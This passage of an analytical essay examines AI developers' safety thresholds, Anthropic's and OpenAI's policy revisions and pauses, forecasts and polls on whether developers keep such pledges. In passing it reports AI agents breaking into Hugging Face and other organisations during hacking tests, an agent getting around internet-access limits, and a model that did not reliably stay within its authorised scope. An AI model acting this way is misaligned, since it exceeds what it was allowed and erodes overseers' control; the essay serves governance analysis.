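Thresholds belong to the last row, where copying others would help least. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition, numerical or verbal. Companies can borrow governance practices from each other and from older industries, but for thresholds they would have to develop something that none of them yet has.

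Most of the companies also kept discretion over major steps like pausing development by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final say. A precise threshold would not help much with this. If a company promises only to consider pausing at a doubling, outsiders know when it will consider pausing but not whether it will do so.

The percentages depend on SaferAI's view of what a good policy contains, and Stelling and her co-authors all worked at SaferAI at the time. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was or whether the company kept it. An exact but lax limit could therefore earn credit. Anthropic's 34% predates the complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026. The finding about risk tolerance is the most robust because it holds for all twelve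 companies and does not depend on how the criteria are weighted.

### Points, grades and warning zones

Anthropic's doubling, OpenAI's one-fifth and xAI's 1 in 20 are the closest that safety policies come to point targets. Each gives outsiders a single number on which to centre their expectations of when the developer will act. The verbal thresholds are more like the European Central Bank's old aim of inflation "below, but close to, 2%", but much vaguer. "Meaningful assistance" could mean raising a novice's chances by a fifth or multiplying them by ten.

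Some developers grade risks in words. Microsoft rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and Anthropic applies similar words to overall risk. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and left its rating for automated research at "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog. These grades resemble the coarse reports in Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk. But unlike the listener in that theory, who knows which interval each word stands for, readers of a risk report do not know whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million.

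Safety policies have no exact equivalent of a central bank's tolerance band, which lies on both sides of a target and allows for misses. A safety buffer lies only on the near side of a threshold and requires action before a model reaches it. Widening a buffer therefore makes a commitment stricter, whereas widening a tolerance band makes it looser.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set such a buffer at a factor of six in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Its tests were meant to give warning while a model was still at least that far from a dangerous capability. The policy used compute to schedule tests rather than to measure danger. Because Anthropic also tested after every fourfold increase, a model that passed one test would face the next before it could reach the threshold.

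The arithmetic behind the sixfold buffer worked, but Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. It dropped the number. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, a model could keep the lower level of safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

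Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, chose an easier-to-measure warning line. In its 2024 policy, it promised to introduce a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. The score is weak evidence about biological weapons or runaway research, but outsiders can repeat the test on any model that Magic releases. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with milder requirements, before its own line for automated research, but it has not set any.

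## What developers did when models approached their thresholds

A safety policy requires little of its developer while models are far from the thresholds. Since 2025, models at Anthropic and OpenAI have come close enough that both companies have had to decide whether a threshold applied and whether to do what they had promised. Both have also revised their rules, sometimes within days or weeks of such a decision.

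| Developer and date | What it had promised | What it found | What it did | Changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help novices make biological weapons | It could not rule this out | Added the safeguards | Loosened eight days earlier |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Safeguards before releasing a model with High biological capability | No definitive evidence either way | Added the safeguards | New policy three months earlier |
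| Anthropic, February 2026 | A pause if safeguards were not ready in time | Higher thresholds possibly within two years | Dropped the pledge | Loosened |
| OpenAI, August–September 2026 | A halt at Critical cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards | Could not rule out Critical, then confirmed it | Paused some work, then released the model with limits | Rewrite announced in between |
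| Anthropic, August–September 2026 | Projects and reports if AI doubled the pace of progress | Faster progress, but less than double | Kept its existing measures | Clarified in July |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The same | A doubling, based on what it expected from future models | Disclosed this, and later announced a delay in training | No new version by 12 November |

### Safeguards without proof of danger

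Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third tier, ASL-3, which combines tighter security, limits on access, and classifiers (separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content). It did this because it could no longer make a good enough case that Opus 4 was unable to help a novice make a biological weapon, although it had not shown that the model could do so.

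OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web. It treated the system as High in biology, although it said it lacked definitive evidence. In February 2026 it applied the same caution to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

A developer that acts unless it can rule out the danger avoids much of the difficulty of measuring a threshold. Anthropic acted without waiting for proof that the biological risk was high. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the company's policy, wrote in February 2026 that it still had no compelling evidence of this, despite nine more months of work and a large randomised trial.

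Karnofsky believes that without the threshold, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Engineers had to build the classifiers into every product and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to handle customers whose harmless requests were blocked. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort, but he doubts that so many departments would have cooperated without the policy.

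However, Anthropic weakened this commitment eight days before the release, when version 2.2 of its policy took effect and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the safeguards' classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier.

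None of these decisions required either company to withhold a model for long. They are evidence that developers will pay for safeguards to release a model, which is a smaller sacrifice than withholding it.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's April 2025 policy called for halting further development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

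On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity risk. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full capabilities.

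The pause in August is the closest any developer has come to halting development because of a published threshold. It was partial and brief. OpenAI's policy allowed this if the new controls were adequate, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

OpenAI was also under pressure because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability in July. On 18 August, Axios reported the company's plans in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI was therefore preparing to change its rules while deciding whether Astra had crossed one of their most serious thresholds.

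### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. The fullest independent analysis is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

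The pledge had always had exceptions. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was close to causing a catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, widened this exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would have to invest significantly in making the case for government action. This clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that many readers thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

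The table shows the main changes they describe.

| Subject | Before | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable | No such commitment |
| Future safeguards | Tiers for two levels beyond current capabilities | Measures for the next level only |
| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | Anthropic's own commitment at a higher tier | A recommendation to the whole industry |
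| First threshold for automated research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Removed, leaving only the threshold for a dramatic acceleration |
| Duty at that first threshold | A documented case that risks are acceptable | No such commitment, though an industry recommendation asks for a similar argument |
| Reporting | Mainly on individual models | Risk reports every three to six months, which can cover internal models |
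| Safety goals | Broad standards for higher tiers | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it had strong evidence that they were better and if it could adopt them at similar cost.

The rewrite changed what happens by default if no company acts. Under the old policy, Anthropic set strict future safeguards and could weaken them if a rival failed to match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do so or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could lead to the same conduct when rivals are careless, but Anthropic no longer has to justify an exception. Instead, critics have to argue that it should do more than it promised.

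Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear risks and removed all references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Anthropic gave no reason. Within six months, hacking by AI agents had become the industry's most visible safety problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's next risk report, Mowshowitz still found it odd that Anthropic left cyber risks out of its main threat models.

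### The argument over the pledge

Anthropic's main defence is that the risk of catastrophe depends on every leading developer. If it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. It also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause.

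Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Staff understood those thresholds to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

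He also thinks that if Anthropic had paused alone, it would have looked alarmist and encouraged its rivals. He can imagine circumstances in which a pause would be right, but doubts that anyone can define them reliably in advance. He says a voluntary pause was not a core aim when he helped METR develop the idea of safety policies in 2023. The aims were to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

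The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that if Anthropic was not going to keep the pledge, it was better to say so in advance. He still considers the pledge a broken promise, because people had relied on it when deciding whether to support the company. The only penalty for breaking it was public anger, so he thinks Anthropic could not fairly treat that anger as another argument against making such pledges.

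Replies to Karnofsky on an online forum focused on what Anthropic employees had said. One critic reported that staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. An employee had also rebuked a doubter by pointing to the policy's clear conditions for a pause. After the policy was rewritten, the employee said he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. His critics answered that a company hasn't committed itself to a rule it can change whenever it wants. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could not change the policy at will, since he had begun pushing for the revision in February 2025 and it had taken a year of hard work.

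Williams and Freund began with a negative view and ended with a more positive one. They had always thought a pause unlikely. They compare three options. Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause, which would put it behind its rivals. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would give it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They prefer the third option, which is to drop the pledge openly and publish more about the risks.

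They also note that the third option gives up the credible signal of a pause, which would have shown that Anthropic considered the danger serious and might have prompted governments to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while announcing a new model would not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

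The case for the third option depends on the quality of the reports. The first report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This is some evidence that publishing the reasoning helps, but testing that reasoning properly took a reviewer with access to non-public material.

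### When a pause pledge can hold

Barro and Gordon's theory of reputation shows why the pledge was fragile. A developer keeps a promise if the gain from breaking it is no larger than the value of being believed in later periods. If a breach destroys trust for good, that value is [δ / (1 − δ)] · V, where V is the value of being believed for one period and δ is how much the developer values the next period relative to the current one. Suppose that breaking a pause pledge is worth 10 to the developer and being believed is worth 2 per period. At δ = 0.8, future trust is worth 8, so the developer breaks the pledge. At δ = 0.9, it is worth 18, so the developer keeps it. The developer switches from breaking the pledge to keeping it at a δ of about 0.83.

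A developer has more to gain from avoiding a pause when a rival is catching up. A pause mostly postpones revenue if no competitor is close, but if one is about to catch up, the developer could also lose customers, staff and influence over how the industry behaves. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Position of the nearest rival | Gain from breaking the pledge | At δ = 0.8 (trust worth 8) | At δ = 0.9 (trust worth 18) |
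|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 4 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Some distance behind | 10 | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| About to overtake | 25 | Breaks it | Breaks it |

Competition can also reduce δ. A developer with a δ of 0.9 might see a 15% chance in each period that a rival will make its reputation irrelevant. Its effective δ is then 0.765, so future trust is worth only about 6.5.

Whether a developer complies also depends on the length of the pause. If the developer loses 4 for each month it pauses, refusing a six-week pause gains it only 6, and it complies even with a δ of 0.8. Refusing a year-long pause gains it 48, which is far more than trust is worth in either case. A developer could therefore keep promises of short delays and abandon an open-ended one without any change in its character.

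Anthropic's old exception was a reasonable response to this problem. It released the company from its pledge only in the last row of the table, where nobody should have expected the company to keep it. The exception resembled Lohmann's escape clause for central banks, which lets the government overrule the banker but penalizes the government for doing so. To use its exception, Anthropic would have had to admit the danger and lobby for regulation, but the company itself would have decided when the exception applied.

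The calculation assumes that the people who care about the promise can punish its breach. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic lost some people's trust because of the rewrite. Investors do not seem to have minded much, since the company went public in November 2026 and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* calls the debut record-breaking. Many investors may prefer a company that has not promised to stop. Being believed is probably more valuable with recruits and regulators, who have other ways to punish the company.

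### From "in line with trends" to a threshold met

After the rewrite, Anthropic clarified the thresholds that its models were approaching. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated definitions for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The July revision to the automated research definition excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. It took effect a week before 15 July, and METR later thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold as of that date.

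That clarification made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic had a sound reason for it, but the timing invites suspicion. Readers cannot tell from the timing alone whether a company is clarifying a definition because it will soon need it or moving the threshold to avoid reaching it.

In September Anthropic still found no doubling of the pace. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's effect on internal research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, according to Mowshowitz, the document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that the pace was at least 1.5 times what it had been earlier.

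Anthropic's share-offering documents then changed quickly, as Zinner shows by comparing three versions. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met and deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

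Investors learned this before most other readers. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Five days before the filing, co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood relative to its policy (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about material facts, which may explain why the filing was more direct than the safety documents.

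In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects to the 9 November judgement that Mythos 5.2, the newest released model, had not met the threshold. He points out that the model is a variant of one of the internal models behind METR's estimate of a near-doubling, and only somewhat weaker than the most advanced of them. He thinks Anthropic could not have been confident that it was below the threshold.

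He accepts Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the separate threshold for novel weapons, but asks what result would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams had produced with it, up from 8.4 days for the previous model. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. After the February rewrite, Chris Painter of METR had warned that danger could rise gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. The exercise is an example of this, because the time saved nearly doubled and there was no stated level at which it would count.

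Crossing the threshold for automated research obliged Anthropic to pursue goals in its roadmap, at least one of which it had already completed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February with a deadline of 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. The company completed it on 6 October. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable targets get results, although Anthropic both set the target and judged the outcome.

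### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed or stopped work in 2026 at real cost. Mostly, these decisions did not follow from a published threshold.

| Decision | Stated reason or trigger | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some internal work on Astra, August | It could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Published threshold |
| OpenAI pauses one kind of training for two weeks, August | Followed the attack on Hugging Face | Incident |
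| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments for several weeks, August | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Incident |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models, September | An agent got around limits on internet access | Incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Internal tests |
| Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks, November | Better safeguards, with no incident involved | Voluntary decision |

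OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models it was preparing to release. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

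Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both explanations involve an incident, whereas Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the shelved release to tests of the model's behaviour.

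Incidents have advantages over thresholds as triggers for action. Nobody has to decide whether a break-in was "significant" when the target was another company's servers, and an outside victim can publicise the break-in if the developer does not. But an incident prompts action only after something has gone wrong, and if-then commitments were supposed to make developers act earlier.

Anthropic's delay is the hardest to classify. The company moved the start of pre-training, the first and most general stage of a model's training, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had raised the standards a new generation of models must meet before training begins, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's recent steps as a voluntary start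 on rules he would like to see in law.

Amodei announced the six-week delay on 30 November, less than three weeks after the company disclosed that it had met its threshold. The extra security work resembles the projects that the threshold triggers, but the policy did not require a delay. Six weeks is a meaningful sacrifice when, as Amodei says, leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It is also a short delay, of the kind the reputation condition predicts a developer can bear.

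He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although The Straits Times notes that he recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. Anthropic's recent internal models finished training roughly six weeks apart. At that rate, a 14-day wait takes up a third of the interval between models, which slows the feedback from one model to the next. A 60-day wait would keep each model out of such research until its successor had finished training, so it could not help improve that successor.

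Amodei has also listed sacrifices Anthropic made earlier, including strict filtering of biology requests and the delayed release of an earlier Mythos model. He was answering the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of Anthropic's failings included the February rewrite. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the company gave up a lot in these cases, but thinks other considerations forced several of the choices. If so, those choices are not good evidence of the company's priorities, because it had no real alternative.

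### Three readings of the record

The pledge's history could reflect time inconsistency, honest learning, or cheap talk from the start. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of revisions.

| Reading | When revisions should come | Which way they should go |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | As an expensive promise is about to fall due | Looser where compliance is costly, unchanged or stricter where it is cheap |
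| Honest learning | After tests turn out to be uninformative | Both ways, and mainly in the tests and definitions |
| Cheap talk from the start | At any time, since the promises never constrain anyone | No consistent direction, with wording that suits the audience |

The pause pledge looks more like cheap talk than the safeguards do. Anthropic put a lot of effort into ASL-3 and annoyed customers with false alarms, which it would have had no reason to do if the whole policy had been empty. The pledge never stopped a model, and Anthropic would decide for itself when the exception to it applied. Employees also gave outsiders firmer assurances than the text did, and one later conceded that early statements, including his own, had shown poor judgement. But people spent a year arguing for the pledge's removal, which they would hardly have done if they had expected it to impose no burden.

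Honest learning explains much of what developers did. Anthropic had already abandoned its sixfold compute buffer because it could not measure such a buffer reliably, and the evidence on biological risk remained ambiguous after a serious attempt to resolve it. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough for harm to be prevented, yet late enough to persuade governments to act.

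What Anthropic learned about measurement does not explain the direction of its February rewrite, though. A company that finds it cannot measure danger could act sooner, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. In the rewrite, Anthropic instead removed the consequence that made an uncertain measurement a problem. It also kept the threshold for a dramatic acceleration, which METR could later measure only to within a factor of about 1.3 to 3.

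Time inconsistency fits that pattern best. Anthropic gave up the pause and the strongest security measures, both of which it expected to need within a few years, and added reports and roadmaps, which are much less demanding. The narrowing of the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 fits too. So does the declaration of November 2026, because Anthropic found it easier to admit that it had crossed a threshold once the admission no longer threatened to stop its work. Karnofsky had predicted this and considers it a benefit.

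Kydland and Prescott's theory does not fit perfectly. In their flood-plain example, nothing unexpected happens between the promise and the breach, whereas Karnofsky says the political prospects for strict regulation had become much worse since 2023. A promise that made sense as a step towards regulation could reasonably lapse when the regulation did not come. But METR's original proposal had recommended exceptions in case rivals rushed ahead, so the people who designed these policies had foreseen the main difficulty. The evidence is also mostly about one company. OpenAI made its revisions around the time of its own threshold decisions, but it did not renounce a pledge as openly, so its motives are harder to infer.

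Amodei has since promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He believes that it can be, which is partly why he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how the company would discover that it was wrong. Unlike the old pledge, which named thresholds that outsiders could argue about, the new promise depends entirely on what Anthropic believes.

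## What outsiders expect of the thresholds, and what law and audit add

Professional forecasters answer regular surveys about inflation, so a central bank can find out whether they expect it to meet its target. AI developers have no similar survey about their safety thresholds, so anyone who wants to know what outsiders expect has to infer it from forecasting sites, opinion polls and what people said when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

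An outsider can hold three separate expectations about a threshold: when a model will reach it, whether the developer will say so, and what the developer will then do. The third is most like the credibility of an inflation target, but most forecasting questions combine the first two. No public dataset appears to track expectations of developers' conduct over time.

### When developers will report a crossing

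The largest set of forecasts comes from a survey that 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. It asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median answers.

| Risk area and change of level | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
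| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI removed the category |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The three forecasts with known outcomes have an average squared error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by. The respondents were also mostly people with a few years' experience in AI who expected rapid progress.

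A respondent who gave the weapons question 30% may have thought that models would stay weak, or that OpenAI would play down the danger. Epoch AI thinks the first explanation matters more but guesses that the second contributed. On a separate question about a hacking benchmark, many of those who explained their forecasts expected developers to avoid reporting high scores because these would bring scrutiny. Only a few dozen people gave reasons, but their answers are the most direct evidence that outsiders doubted developers' candour.

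Respondents also had to predict how OpenAI would edit its policy. When the company replaced its risk categories in April 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) concluded in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the weapons question could no longer have a clear answer, though Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. Bettors faced a similar problem with Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, a bet on which danger would first put an Anthropic model in the ASL-3 tier. Its creator rewrote the criteria after Anthropic restructured its policy.

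Forecasts of later thresholds come from very few people. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025) had one forecaster in November 2025, who expected High in April 2026 and Critical in April 2027. OpenAI reached High about two and a half months earlier than forecast, and Critical about eight months earlier. In October 2025, the only forecaster on Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels* (2025) still expected High in April 2026, although OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High since July. The forecaster may not have updated the answer, or may not have counted a precautionary decision as crossing the threshold.

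More people were interested in automated research. In Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025), 42 forecasters expected OpenAI to report the High level in April 2029 and the Critical level in October 2032. Including an exact number in a question does not by itself attract forecasters. Nobody answered Metaculus' *When will 75% accuracy be reached on LAB-Bench Cloning Scenarios* (2025), which asked about a score on a biology test.

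Wording can matter as much as technology in these forecasts. In October 2026, a month after OpenAI announced its "automated research intern", FutureSearch (2026) gave only a 43% chance that the system met the milestone being forecast. The doubt was about whether the system counted as "autonomous".

### Whether a developer will stop

One betting market did cover a promise. In Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*, people bet play money on whether the commitments would make Anthropic pause scaling for at least one month. The implied probability was about 35% soon after the market opened in 2023. It was 21% in February 2025, according to Manifold, 11% that October, and close to zero after Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

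This price is the nearest thing to a record of how outsiders' belief in a safety commitment changed, but it combines the probability that Anthropic's safeguards would be late with the probability that Anthropic would then keep its word and pause. If traders saw a 30% chance of late safeguards and a 70% chance that Anthropic would then pause, they would price a pause at 21%. They would arrive at the same price if the two probabilities were reversed, although they would then trust the company far less.

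The fall in 2025 therefore does not necessarily mean that trust fell. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards that May without a long pause, so one of the main events that could have led to one had passed. The market also had only 29 traders.

Its creator planned for the possibility that Anthropic would drop its commitments. The answer would then be no unless the new commitments were roughly stricter, because the old ones "did indeed not really matter". One commenter thought a token pause was fairly likely but gave only about a 5% chance to a pause long enough to solve the safety problems.

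Other questions covered pauses for any safety reason. In December 2024, 81 Metaculus forecasters gave a 4% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a halt to all training runs above a certain size before 2026 (*Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing*). An earlier question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), covered pauses in response to dangerous capabilities before 2025, and it resolved no for all three companies.

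By June 2026, traders on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events, put the chance of a safety pause before 2027 at 13%, in a market listed in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. The terms were easy to meet, since Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* counts a pause in training any model, or in any other AI research, at any of four companies. Two months later OpenAI announced a two-week pause that seems to meet them, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The traders may have underestimated developers' willingness to stop, but the pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone should have expected a threshold to stop them.

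### What people thought the pledge meant

Some readers understood Anthropic's old policy as a plain promise. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, summarised it in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* as meaning that if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky concedes that people could easily have thought the company was committing itself irrevocably, though he points out that it could always revise the policy.

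Others had been sceptical from the start. In 2023 one reader of the first policy argued that Anthropic could work through its list of security measures and carry on, and that its commitment for the next tier required little more than publishing a plan. Readers of the same text therefore ranged from nearly certain that Anthropic would stop to nearly certain that it would not. Whatever their average, these expectations failed Kumar and colleagues' test of agreement. But the evidence consists of recollections and arguments from people who felt strongly enough to comment, and many of the recollections date from after the pledge was gone.

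### Trust in AI companies generally

Opinion polls have larger and more representative samples, but they ask about companies in general.

| Poll | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | August 2023 | 82% do not trust technology executives to regulate themselves |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 59% have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly |
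| Gallup | 2026 | 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 2026 | 73% worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies |

The first result comes from a list compiled by Public Citizen, a consumer group. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives Pew's wording, and The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives Pew's overall figures. The other results come from Gallup (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and elbalad.news' *استطلاع*, an Arabic report on the Quinnipiac poll.

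Gallup asks the same question every year, but about all businesses that use AI. None of the polls measures whether people expect a particular company to do what its policy promises. Someone who distrusts AI executives could still expect them to add safeguards that cost little, and someone who trusts their intentions could still expect competition to keep them from following through.

Many Americans want outside enforcement. In a June 2026 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review, according to its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% favoured independent safety standards. Yet Pew found even less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI than in the companies, and 67% had little or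 no confidence in the government on this.

### A study that would measure the missing expectation

A better study would ask the same people, every three months, for three probabilities: that a model will reach a given threshold within a year, that the developer will announce it within 30 days if it happens, and that the developer will then take the promised action within 60 days. An independent panel would decide whether a model had reached the threshold, because otherwise a developer could avoid being counted as breaking its commitment by not admitting that the model had reached it.

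Forecasters can answer conditional questions of this kind. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The proposed study would instead ask what a developer would do once its model had such an ability.

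To isolate the effect of format, researchers could describe one fictional developer and randomly vary a single sentence of its policy. One group would read that the developer pauses when AI doubles the pace of progress. A second would read the same number with a band, such as a mandatory review from 1.5 times and a pause at 2 times. A third would read only that it pauses at a "dramatic acceleration". Each group would answer questions about the developer, then answer them again after learning that a rival was about to overtake it.

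The main outcomes would be the average probability that the developer acts, the spread of answers, and the change after the news. If the average fell from 60% to 55% with the number but from 60% to 35% with the verbal threshold, the number would have helped the promise hold up better after the news. If all the averages fell to 35%, the format would have made no difference.

If answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the study would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two formats. The biology study's 68 participants, split between two formats, would provide 34 per group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or larger.

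Fictional developers have no track record, so the same panel should also follow real thresholds. Following real thresholds could not isolate the effect of format, because Anthropic and OpenAI differ in much more than wording, but it would supply the missing time series. Existing surveys do not seem to be moving toward this. For example, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* advertises questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion.

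### Compute lines and definitions of harm

Legislators have at least set thresholds that apply to more than one company. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic, or society-wide, risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York uses the same figure, which had appeared in a 2023 US executive order.

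A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

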